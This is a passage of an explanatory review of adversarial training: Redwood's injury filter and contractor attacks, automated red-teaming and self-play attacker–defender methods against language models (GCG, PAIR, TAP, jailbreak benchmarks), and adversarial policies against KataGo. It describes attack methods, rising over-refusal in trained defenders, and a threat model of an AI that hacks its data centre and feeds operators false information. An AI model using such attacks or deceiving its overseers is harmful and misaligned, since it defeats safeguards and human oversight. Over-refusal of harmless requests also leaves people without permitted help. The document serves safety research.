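The main test on ordinary text used 100,033 new snippets, which the team collected without searching for injuries. Two people labelled each one, and a third settled disagreements. The labellers found 2,447 injurious completions.

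| Filter | Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | Harmless text rejected | Estimated injuries per 100,000 accepted completions (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With contractors' examples | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With tool-assisted rewrites added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The other two columns give a rough estimate of the last. The test set contained 97,586 harmless completions. The final filter accepted 75.5% of them, or about 73,700, along with 2 injurious ones, which is about 2.7 injurious completions per 100,000 accepted.

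This simple ratio gives too little weight to dangerous prompts, on which the filter rejects more drafts before accepting one. The team corrected for this by generating 100 further completions for a prompt and measuring what share the filter accepted. A prompt's weight is 1 divided by that share, so if the filter accepts one draft in 20, the prompt counts 20 times as much as one where it accepts everything. The estimate is the total weight of accepted injurious snippets divided by the total weight of all accepted snippets. For the final filter, it is 2.2 per 100,000, or about one in 45,000.

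The baseline and the final filter each missed two injuries, so the difference between 3.0 and 2.2 comes mostly from the weights of a few prompts. Two or three misses are too few to rank the filters, and the team warns that the true rates could be substantially higher, because the test may have missed rare failures on heavily weighted prompts. The filters' error rates were also about the same at looser thresholds, where every filter missed more injuries, which counts against one reader's suggestion that the strict thresholds had made differences hard to see.

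The baseline filter, which used ordinary training and a strict threshold but no adversarial examples, reduced injuries from about 2,400 per 100,000 completions to about 3. Adversarial training did not measurably change the rate on ordinary text, which Ziegler told Filan was unsurprising in hindsight. At the final filter's rate, about 220 sentences in ten million would still be injurious, far short of the standard of avoiding even one.

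The missed passages slightly favour the final filter, though the difference rests on a single passage, which is very little evidence. Of the four different passages that at least one filter missed, the researchers considered only one clearly injurious, a completion that mentions the death of a new character. The three earlier filters all missed it and the final one caught it. The final filter's two misses were a vague hint that somebody had once died and a remark that a man "didn't look so good", which could have meant that he was drunk.

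Adversarial training did no visible harm to Redwood's filter, whose final version rejected about as much harmless text as the baseline. In the experiment by Dinan and colleagues, by contrast, three rounds of attacks made the classifier raise many more false alarms on the ordinary comments it had originally learned from. It caught 86% of offensive comments, up from about 82%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 85% to 71%.

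### How long it took to break the filter

To measure robustness against attack, the team timed contractors as they tried to get injurious text past each filter. Every day for two weeks, each contractor received a randomly chosen filter without being told which one. The contractors rewrote injurious completions that the generator had produced for ordinary prompts, and other contractors later checked that the successful rewrites still contained an injury. The team divided the total time spent on each filter by the number of successes.

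With the rewriting tools, contractors took an average of 13 minutes per successful attack on the baseline filter (95% interval 12 to 14) and 26 minutes on the final filter (24 to 29). In a smaller experiment without the tools, the average rose from 20 minutes (16 to 24) to 44 (31 to 67), so adversarial training multiplied the time needed by 2.2 (1.5 to 3.5).

This improvement is real but small. Redwood put the cost of 13 minutes of a contractor's time at about $8, so at the same rate adversarial training raised the cost of finding a failure to about $16. In Christiano's illustrative calculation, training on each failure doubled the time needed to find the next. In this experiment, the time doubled once after training on about 19,000 adversarial examples, roughly 6,400 of which were injurious.

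Most of the tool-assisted attack's saving over random sampling came from having a person search deliberately. In head-to-head comparisons, the tools made contractors on average about 1.5 times as fast against the baseline and 1.7 times as fast against the final filter, which Redwood later rounded to a twofold speed-up. Redwood had first announced that the attack was about 1,000 times cheaper than finding a failure by random sampling, which would have meant labelling some 30,000 snippets for around $10,000. A reader correctly objected that contractors without the tools would also have done far better than random sampling.

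The attacks that fooled the final filter were also milder. A researcher rated ten passages per filter for how blatant and severe the injury was, without knowing which filter each had fooled. Ratings tended to be lower for the later filters. The worst of the ten that fooled the baseline explicitly mentioned a lost hand, while the worst that fooled the final filter only implied that a character's father had already died. With one rater and 40 passages, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the doubling of the time contractors spent on the final filter may understate the gain against blatant injuries.

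Disagreement among labellers also makes the times harder to interpret. They disagreed about 10% of the adversarial examples, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a miscommunication with the labelling company, they could not answer "unsure" in the final tests, so many borderline passages counted as injuries. The 26 minutes is therefore the time needed to find a passage that labellers would count as an injury if they had to choose, which is a looser standard than a catastrophe everyone would recognise.

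### Testing each filter on attacks against the others

The team also ran every filter on the rewrites that had fooled each of the others. Later filters missed fewer of these than earlier ones did. The final filter caught most of the rewrites that had fooled its predecessors, but rewrites that fooled the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones.

This result suggests that most of the final filter's remaining weaknesses were there from the start. A common worry about adversarial training is that correcting one weakness might create another. If that had happened often here, attacks on the final filter should often have failed against filters that lacked the new weaknesses.

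Some robustness also transferred from one attack to another. The tool-assisted attack took longer against filters trained only on contractors' original examples and paraphrases than against the baseline, even though those filters' training included no tool-assisted rewrites. However, all the attacks used much the same method. Contractors watched a score and changed the text until it fell, and Ziegler told Filan that they relied on only a handful of strategies. A filter could learn to resist those strategies and remain weak against others, so these tests do not measure how well it would resist an attacker who searched differently.

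### The attempt to train a machine adversary

Human attackers were the slowest part of the process, and the researchers tried to replace them. According to Ziegler, published methods for automatically attacking language classifiers were weak. These methods can change words until the filter accepts a passage, but a person still has to check that the passage contains an injury. A model that could check this reliably would be a better filter than the one under attack.

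When the team tried to train a language model as the adversary, they ran into the same problem. With no automatic way to recognise an injury, they trained two filters on somewhat different data and rewarded the language model for writing passages on which the two disagreed strongly. When two filters disagree, at least one must be wrong, but often the mistake was that one had rejected harmless text, and the team needed injuries that a filter had accepted. The model also kept producing similar passages. The team dropped the approach without measuring it carefully.

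Redwood had earlier argued that such an adversary was unlikely to work. An adversary and a filter that start from the same model have roughly the same knowledge, so the filter could have learned to use whatever knowledge let the adversary reliably write injuries. Filan objected that people label the adversary's output, which gives the filter new information. Ziegler agreed that the original argument was overstated. He still doubted that an adversary could reliably defeat a filter built from the same model, but thought it could help find the passages most worth labelling. Later researchers had more success with trained attacker models, on tasks where a program or another model could evaluate the result.

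### The later reassessment

Some months after announcing the results, Redwood's researchers said their original tone had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression of how much they had achieved. They had hoped for a system that, as far as they could tell, never produced an injury. But failures still turned up in random samples, and adversarial training had neither measurably reduced their rate nor eliminated the blatant ones.

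They also reported two follow-up results, which they described as quick analysis. One was a new attack on the final filter. A researcher using the rewriting tools took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character dies suddenly and unmistakably. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below its threshold of 0.18%. This shows that the filter could miss an injury obvious to any reader, but not that the generator would ever have produced such a sentence, because the researcher wrote the completion as well as the prompt. The paper's appendix contains a very similar passage, with a reported search time of about an hour.

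The other result concerned how well the filter had learned from its adversarial data. The team tested it on tool-assisted rewrites held back from training, and it gave over 99% of them a probability below 50% of being injurious. Redwood compared this with a figure of 79% for the share of training rewrites that labellers had marked as injurious, but the paper's own table gives 62% for the training set and 67% for the held-back set. Even with the lower figures, the filter must have given nearly all of the injurious held-back rewrites a probability below 50%.

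This is consistent with the paper, in which the final filter misses very few of the held-back rewrites, because the two results used different thresholds. At the strict setting, the filter rejects a passage that scores only 0.18%. The filter had learned to score the rewrites high enough to reject them, but not to identify them as injuries. Some may also have scored above 0.18% from the beginning, since contractors collecting training data only had to get below 5%.

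### Why adversarial training achieved so little

Redwood's researchers offered several explanations, which they called informed speculation, for why the filter still missed blatant injuries. The simplest is that most of its training examples were borderline. The team had told contractors to lower the filter's score as far as possible while keeping the passage injurious, and the easiest way to do that is to make the injury faint. The researchers thought they should have rewarded contractors for the most blatant injuries they could get past the filter.

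The researchers also thought they had retrained the filter too rarely. They retrained it only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, so a contractor who found a trick that worked could keep using it. Retraining after every small batch might have quickly stopped each trick from working and forced contractors to look for new ones.

The 20-round experiment by Wallace and colleagues supports this explanation. Workers who faced a fixed model kept fooling it at about the same rate with sentences that grew no more complex, while those who faced a regularly updated model fooled it less often over time and wrote increasingly complex sentences. After 20 rounds, the second group's examples also produced a more accurate model. But frequent updates did not bring reliability near the level Redwood wanted. With about 700 training examples for each of the ten paragraphs, the best model of the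 original type reached 84.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for people. Updating made only a small difference when the researchers trained a newer model on the same data, which reached 85.8% with examples written against the updated model and 84.6% with those written against the fixed one.

The researchers' third explanation, which casts more doubt on the method itself, was that much of the measured improvement might have come from the filter recognising signs of an attack. The attack repeatedly swaps words to lower the filter's score, which tends to leave stilted prose. In the training data, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, compared with 10% of ordinary snippets, so a filter could do better on these rewrites just by treating stilted prose as suspicious. That would make it harder to break with this attack, but no better at recognising injuries.

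Several of the results fit this explanation. With a threshold of 0.18%, even a slightly raised injury score is enough for rejection, and the filter did give the rewrites slightly raised scores without rating them as likely injuries. The failure rate on ordinary text, which carries no signs of an attack, did not measurably change. However, filters trained without any tool-assisted rewrites also became harder to break with the tool, so different attacks would have to share the same signs. A small model that had learned a little about subtle injuries from too few examples might also produce all of these results. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed attacks that looked like ordinary stories. The researchers expected that more rounds of training would have pushed contractors towards such attacks, since recognisable ones would have stopped working.

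They also expected the problem to persist with much more capable systems. If a model can always distinguish an adversary's examples from ordinary inputs, it may learn to be robust only against that adversary.

### Catastrophes that require competence

The researchers' last explanation was that they had chosen the wrong kind of task. The filter could fail simply because it didn't understand a passage, and the definition of injury was so broad that there were thousands of things to understand. One commenter's example was a sentence saying that a character's mitochondria "were liberated", which implies serious harm only to a reader who knows some biology. A larger model would probably do better on such cases, but that improvement would reveal little about whether adversarial training can stop a capable system from doing something it is able to do.

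Another reader gave GPT-3 the passage about the character's sudden death. GPT-3 missed the injury when asked directly, but found it easily when told to go through the text step by step. This suggests that more skill would have prevented the failure. Someone from the project replied that a passage designed to fool one model would naturally fail to fool another, and that the fair test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tools.

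Redwood was mainly concerned about catastrophes that a system can cause only if it is competent. Its example was an AI system that hacks into the data centre where it runs and feeds its operators false information to make everything look normal. A system is very unlikely to do this by accident. It also needs no extra skill to avoid doing so, which the researchers regarded as one of the main reasons for optimism about alignment.

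They suggested that the experiment would have been closer to this case if it had counted only vividly described injuries as failures and had trained the generator itself instead of a filter. A weak generator would then almost never fail, because describing an injury vividly takes some skill, and a generator with that skill should be able to learn to avoid such descriptions. Ziegler told Filan that he also wished they had left a safety margin by training the filter to reject a wide range of injuries but counting only a narrow core as failures in the test. He thought that even a narrow definition would not quite make failure depend on deliberate, coherent action.

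These changes, like Christiano's focus on malign failures, would make the experiment more informative about misaligned systems but would largely leave out disasters caused by incompetence.

### Criticism and replies

When the results first appeared, one reader asked whether the project had worked. He had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude, enough that an unaided person could not find a failure, and he thought a doubling left the difficulty about the same. Ziegler agreed that he had hoped for more, but said that 4,900 tool-assisted examples are not many for a model with 304 million parameters. He expected larger models to learn more from each example. He also guessed that finding a clear failure without tools would take at least several hours. The unaided contractors needed only 44 minutes per success, but most of their examples were indirect injuries, so their times do not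 show whether he was right about clear failures.

Other critics called the failure entirely predictable. Hundreds or even thousands of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend models against adversarial examples, with little success. Even when the changes to pictures were barely perceptible, the best-defended model on a standard image test gave the right answer less than half the time.

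Dan H, a machine-learning researcher commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the project should be compared with earlier efforts to collect adversarial examples for text models, at Meta and elsewhere, rather than with work on defending image classifiers. He cited the work of Dinan and Wallace and their colleagues. He considered the approach underexplored and was glad that Redwood had tried it, but he wanted experimental evidence that such research improves safety more than it improves models' general abilities. A member of the project accepted the comparison. In their own informal comparison, they had beaten one of Meta's adversarially trained text classifiers by hand in about ten minutes, but had needed the rewriting tools to beat Redwood's filter.

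Another commenter thought the project had taken on two difficult goals at once. It let the adversary write anything, and it defined failure by human judgement, which made every example expensive to check. The commenter found both goals interesting but thought that Redwood cared mainly about the first and that including the second was a mistake.

Redwood's researchers said the experiment had not shown adversarial training to be ineffective, because their own choices might explain the outcome: a small model, borderline examples, a single update during the strongest attack and an unsuitable task. They took the results as evidence that robustness on a difficult task would not come easily "while making lots of mistakes". This is a fair reading, since the failure had so many possible causes, but it also means the experiment gives little reason to expect a better-run version to succeed.

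Redwood next worked on simpler tasks in which a program could check every output. Its researchers no longer had to wait for contractors, so they could run many more rounds and test their explanations directly, for example by studying whether a model must train on the worst failures and how often it needs updating.

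## Laboratory experiments with language models as the adversary

A language model writes attacks much faster and more cheaply than Redwood's contractors could, so developers can update both the attacker and the defender hundreds of times in a single training run. This also requires replacing the human labelers. In most of the experiments below, a classifier or another language model decides whether an attack succeeded, and any harmful answer it misses never becomes a training example.

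### The first attacker models

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 attacks written by people. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot built on the same model. A smaller classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. The attacker had only a one-line prompt to guide it, and 18,444 of its questions (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

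Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces text, receives a score for it and becomes more likely to produce text that scores well. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible usually worked. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model preserved more variety but lowered the success rate. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of paid human adversaries. The human adversaries' questions were more often offensive themselves (36%, against at most 19% for the trained attackers), so the people and the models probably tried different kinds of questions.

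Perez and colleagues searched for the chatbot's failures but did not retrain it. They cautioned that if no question had drawn a harmful reply, this would have been evidence of low risk only for the kinds of question they had tested.

Ge and colleagues added the retraining step in *MART* (2023). In each round, the attacker model trained on its own successful attacks and the defender model trained on safe answers to them. After four rounds, the rate of harmful answers on their test prompts had fallen by up to about 85%. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a model against GCG, an automatic attack that uses gradients to find a string of text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The model became much harder to break with GCG, but Andriushchenko and colleagues later got it to comply with every request in their test by adapting an attack to it.

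### Rewards in the self-play game

When the attacker and defender take turns training, each faces a fixed opponent, whereas self-play trains both at once. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a self-play method in which a single model plays both roles. As attacker, the model rewrites requests, disguising harmful ones and making harmless ones look suspicious without changing what they ask for. As defender, it answers the rewritten requests. In both roles, it reasons privately before writing anything its opponent can see.

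A judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing only when it should. If each reward is worth one point, the possible results are these:

| Request | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +2 | −2 |
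| Harmful | Replies safely without refusing | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helps | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | 0 | 0 |

This is a zero-sum game because the two rewards always add up to zero. The harmless requests are there to stop the defender from winning by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues use game theory to argue that the defender should end up safe. Suppose that harmful answers score below zero and a plain refusal scores exactly zero, which differs slightly from the scoring in the table. The defender can guarantee itself at least zero by always refusing, so it must score at least zero at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. At equilibrium, no prompt can draw a harmful answer, because the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the defender's score below zero.

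The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is difficult in practice, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. A further difficulty for high-stakes reliability is that a language model chooses its answers partly at random, so the argument limits only the average score on each prompt. A defender that scored −1 for a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and +1 the rest of the time would average 0.98, well above zero. Self-RedTeam's actual training also adds rewards outside the zero-sum game, for keeping to the required format and preserving the meaning of the original request.

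In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a zero-sum game, in which the attacker's reward is the opposite of the defender's, makes the attacker's task too easy. Their defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and deflect harmful ones by offering related but safe information. In a zero-sum game, the attacker could win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good deflection. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender gives a helpful answer to a harmful request or a good deflection of a harmless one. Both sides do badly if the defender writes gibberish, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

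AdvGame also uses separate models for the attacker and defender. Paulus and colleagues reason that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe as a defender. They also worry that a shared model might learn to refuse to attack. Liu and colleagues chose a shared model partly to save computing resources.

### How GRPO turns rewards into learning

A reward tells the model how good an answer was, but training also needs something to compare it with. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, compares several answers to the same task. If the model produces G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

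Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the group's mean reward and σ its standard deviation.

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks for the same goal, and the judge scores them 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.346. The first attack has an advantage of (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.346 ≈ 1.73, and the others each have (0.1 − 0.3) / 0.346 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the first attack's wording more likely and the others' wording less likely. A limit on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the starting model stop one lucky attack from changing the model too much.

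In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train separate attacker and defender models in a method called AdvGRPO. When every answer in a group receives the same reward, the rewards' standard deviation is zero and GRPO's advantage formula, which divides by it, is undefined. They set the advantage to zero in that case, so the model learns nothing from the group. This seriously limits training against rare failures. If the reward were pass-or-fail and the defender failed once in a thousand answers, a group of eight answers would contain a failure less than 1% of the time, and the defender would learn nothing about avoiding it from more than 99% of groups.

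Bullwinkel and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. When both models started untrained, the defender quickly dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, and it then had little left to learn from. They therefore trained the attacker alone before starting the joint game. They also used graded scores instead of pass or fail. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, rated each answer from 0 to 10 for relevance to the harmful goal (a), harmful content (c) and detail (d), and the attacker's main reward was

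a(c + d) / 200

Under this formula, a relevant and detailed answer with no harmful content can score 0.5 out of 1. The defender learns to lower an average of such scores, which is not quite the same as learning to avoid an outcome defined in advance as a catastrophe.

Self-RedTeam uses a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, which compares each answer with everything the model produced in the same role in that batch. AdvGame's main version has the judge pick the better of two answers, because Paulus and colleagues consider such comparisons more reliable than numerical scores.

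### What joint training did to attack success rates

All three groups trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available Alibaba model with about 7 billion parameters. The table gives each group's own results before and after training. WildJailbreak contains machine-written attacks as well as harmless requests made to look suspicious, and DAN contains jailbreaks that people shared online. The attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that succeeded.

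| Method | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | DAN attacks that succeeded | Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| AdvGame | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100% → 94.4% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 85.9% → 31.7% | 39.3% → 25.7% | 99.2% → 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

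Every method helped, and AdvGame lowered attack success the most. But the groups used different judges, so the same model, before adversarial training, fails on 69.6% of WildJailbreak attacks in one study and about 86% in the others. The choice of judge can also determine whether a study finds an improvement. When Paulus and colleagues tested the Self-RedTeam model that Liu and colleagues had released, 36.3% of DAN attacks succeeded, the same as before training.

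These rates are also very high for a system that must never fail. The lowest rate that Paulus and colleagues report for AdvGame is 1.2%, or about one success in 80 prompts, on the attacks in a collection called WildGuardTest. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no failures on one set of plainly worded harmful requests, but it failed on 37.2% of the disguised requests in WildJailbreak.

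AdvGame increased over-refusal much more in some models than in others. Qwen became only slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, but Llama 3.1, a Meta model of similar size, went from answering 98.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests to 69.9%. This drop did not show up on XSTest, a different set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where the same Llama model went from answering 84.4% to 88.0%.

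Fixed collections of attacks may miss weaknesses specific to a newly trained model, so Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks directly against each one. PAIR and TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a request until it works, succeeded on 45.0% and 48.8% of harmful requests against the original Qwen model and on 7.2% and 10.0% after AdvGame. GCG's success rate fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The smaller gain is unsurprising, because AdvGame trains against readable text and GCG usually produces strings that look like nonsense. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%.

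Liu and colleagues ran a different set of attacks on their own models. Against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, PAIR's success rate halved, from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam's game lasts a single turn, so the defender was never trained against attacks that build up gradually.

### How much the adversary contributed

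A model that improves in one of these games might have improved almost as much by training on ordinary attacks with the same judge. Liu and colleagues tested this by training the 14-billion-parameter model only as a defender, on a fixed set of prompts. On WildJailbreak, 37.2% of attacks succeeded against the model trained in the full game, compared with 50.5% against the defender-only model. On DAN, the rates were about the same (10.6% and 10.4%).

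Paulus and colleagues tried an attacker that learned the required format but did not learn to attack better. With this weaker opponent, AdvGame's failure rate was 16.6% instead of 8.5% on WildJailbreak, and 15.0% instead of 10.3% on DAN. On HarmBench the rates were close, at 5.1% and 4.7%. An attacker that learns to attack better therefore helps, but other parts of the method had larger effects. The WildJailbreak rate rose to 30.8% when the judge scored answers one at a time instead of comparing pairs. It rose to 49.5% when the models generated their training text with their latest parameters instead of a running average of recent ones.

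Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker was safer than one trained against a 7-billion-parameter attacker on all four collections of attacks, but it also refused more harmless requests. They ran each setting only once. In a separate test with three runs per version, skipping the attacker's preliminary training raised the average WildJailbreak failure rate from 21.8% to 32.1%. The runs without preliminary training varied so much (a standard deviation of 16.9 percentage points) that the size of the effect is uncertain.

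Attacking also seems to be a skill models have to learn. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried several models stripped of their safety training, and most of them made poor attackers. One based on Llama 3.1 succeeded on about 14% of harmful requests against GPT-4.1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to attack over several turns reached 90% to 91%, even with its original safety training left in place. It also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three other models it had never faced, so many of the weaknesses it exploits must be common to models from different developers.

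### When the attacker settles on one tactic

The "invisible" questions were an early case of a problem that has persisted. Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker for whatever works, so an attacker with one reliable tactic gains little by trying others. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. In the self-play version, where the defender learns to resist each tactic, no single tactic accounted for more than 30%.

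An attacker's range of tactics can narrow during training even when the defender is being trained too. This happened in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiment, and they suspect it is why their defender remained fairly weak on DAN's jailbreaks, which are written in other styles.

An attacker trained alone against GPT-4.1 presented almost every harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. Two attempts to make its attacks more varied adjusted entropy, which here measures how unpredictable the attacker's next piece of text is. The first added a bonus for unpredictability at the start of each attack. The wording became somewhat more varied, but attack success fell from 83.9% to 73.4%, and a slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. Some attacks now posed as documentaries or training courses, but they still wrapped the harmful request in an innocent fictional or professional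 setting. The second attempt rebalanced the training updates so that entropy stayed roughly constant, which changed neither the success rate nor the tactic.

GRPO helps to explain why these remedies failed. It gives a negative advantage to a new tactic that scores below the group's average, even if the tactic would have become effective with more training. Varying the wording of attacks does not change this. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding attacks that use a different strategy from earlier ones, giving the attacker varied instructions, or adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training.

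Collapse also makes the attacker's success rate during training a misleading measure of robustness. When the rate levels off at a low value, the defender may have become robust, or it may only have learned to recognise the few tactics that the attacker still uses. Bullwinkel and colleagues stopped training when the attack reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender more closely to the attacker's narrow range of tactics.

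### Attacking towards goals outside the training set

Another way to widen the search is to train an attacker that accepts any goal described in ordinary language, as Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues did at NVIDIA in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). A large language model turned each goal into specific examples, suggested ways to disguise the request and wrote a marking scheme. The researchers then used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write attacks, with a reward of 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output in the wrong format.

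The best attacker, chosen by its score on a validation set, succeeded 85% of the time on goals from its training set, compared with 33.9% for the untrained model. On goals that Padmakumar and colleagues had held back from training, it succeeded 29.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for the untrained model, and another version of the attacker reached 37.8%. Part of the gap between 85% and 29.4% may come from the scoring, because a language model judged success on the familiar goals, while fixed programs with stricter criteria judged most of the unfamiliar ones. Even so, training raised the attacker's success rate far more on familiar goals than on unfamiliar ones. On some unfamiliar goals, performance peaked early in training and then declined as the attacker specialised.

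A few of the failures occurred because the large model had altered the goals so much when preparing the examples that the attacker was pursuing something different from what the programs checked for. The attacker's success rate on those goals was zero, which anyone reading only the scores could have mistaken for robustness.

Padmakumar and colleagues also tried rewarding the attacker for variety. In some runs, its attacks became more varied and succeeded more often on new goals, but other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers. The researchers did not train a defender, so it remains unknown whether training against a general-purpose attacker would make a defender safer across a wider range of goals.

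### Larger models and more computing power

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) examined how robustness changes with scale, using models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most were classifiers for simple tasks, such as recognising spam or deciding whether a film review was positive. Success was therefore easy to define. An attack succeeded if it added text that changed the model's answer from right to wrong without changing the true answer.

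Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task about word length, size made no difference. Ganguli and colleagues had found similarly mixed results with human attackers and three sizes of chatbot. Models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless became harder to attack as size increased, while the other types showed no trend.

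Adversarial training worked much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mix of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more computation overall, because each round required more.

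Howe and colleagues then measured how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed 2% of the time, and how this grew as the defender used more for adversarial training. If the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker could keep its success rate at 2% by increasing its own, but by less than double. This held for every model size in the main comparison, so for a model of fixed size, each additional doubling helps the attacker more than the defender.

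This result concerns growth rates, so the defender can still have the advantage for a while. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the compute of a model's original training succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as one such attack, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. But the measured compute needed for attacks grew more slowly than the compute used for defence, so the attacker can catch up while increasing compute more slowly than the defender. This differs from Christiano's 2ᴺ rule, under which each new failure is twice as hard to find as the last.

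For a given amount of adversarial training compute, larger models took more compute to attack, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if models keep growing. This extrapolates from small classifiers and a particular attack. A 2% attack success rate is also too high when a single failure is unacceptable, and the experiment does not show that the same trend would hold at one in a million.

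### From weak attacks to strong ones

Developers can train only against attacks they have, while the attacks their systems meet may be stronger or simply different. Howe and colleagues tested several such cases:

- Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that builds up its text without using gradients. The protection carried over at every model size.
- Models trained against GCG remained more robust when the attacker ran GCG for longer than it had during training.
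- Training against random strings of text gave limited protection against GCG. In small models, GCG's success rate fell from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less.
- Models trained against text at the end of the input were tested with the attacking text moved. When it appeared slightly earlier, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it came at the very beginning, no model was reliably protected, although this test used only one run.

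In the last case, GCG still searched for a short string in the same way, but moving that string to the other end of the input was enough to defeat the training. Strength is therefore a poor guide to whether protection will carry over unless the new attack also resembles the old one. AdvGame's results fit this pattern, with large gains against other attacks that use readable text and smaller gains against GCG.

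A stronger adversary is better to train against because it covers more of the weaker attacks. In the AdvGRPO experiment, training against the larger attacker produced the safer defender. But the adversary must also try different kinds of attack, and neither more computing power nor a higher success rate guarantees that it will.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

Go gives a cleaner test of repeated adversarial training because the rules decide who wins, so there is no judge to fool. The adversary that beat the superhuman program KataGo led it to form a ring of stones and then captured the ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which this attack was under way. KataGo gradually became immune to the original adversary. When the researchers trained the adversary further,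 it began winning again, although each gain in its win rate now required more computing power.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran nine rounds of adversarial training on the Go program KataGo. In each round they trained KataGo until it could beat the latest adversary, then trained that adversary until it could usually win again or had used up its budget. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, a far larger share than KataGo's developers had used. With moderate time to search ahead, the final version nearly always beat the adversaries from earlier rounds.

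Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. Its training used less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games when that program examined 512 positions per move, well above the level needed for superhuman play. The new adversary had found another version of the ring attack. People find the versions similar and equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning a general defense.

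The training did make attacks require more resources. The final version was harder to beat than the original when it searched further ahead, and the new adversary became much less effective. But the adversary from the ninth round, which had used 26% of the defended program's computing power, still won 42% of games when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

Other defences also failed. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a different type of neural network, but ring attacks beat it too. KataGo's developers trained a version of it on examples of the ring attack, and that version lost 91% of games to an adversary that used a different trick, getting the program to give away two stones for no reason. Tseng and colleagues had started this adversary from an early stage of training, before it had learned the ring attack, so that it would explore more widely.

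They suspect that self-play partly caused the original weakness. A program that practises only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side exploits them. Self-RedTeam also uses a single model as attacker and defender, so Liu and colleagues' tests with outside attacks are better evidence of its robustness than the defender's success in its own game. But unlike Tseng and colleagues' new adversary, none of those attackers had trained against the finished system it attacked.

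## Experiments with planted failures and attacks on internal activations

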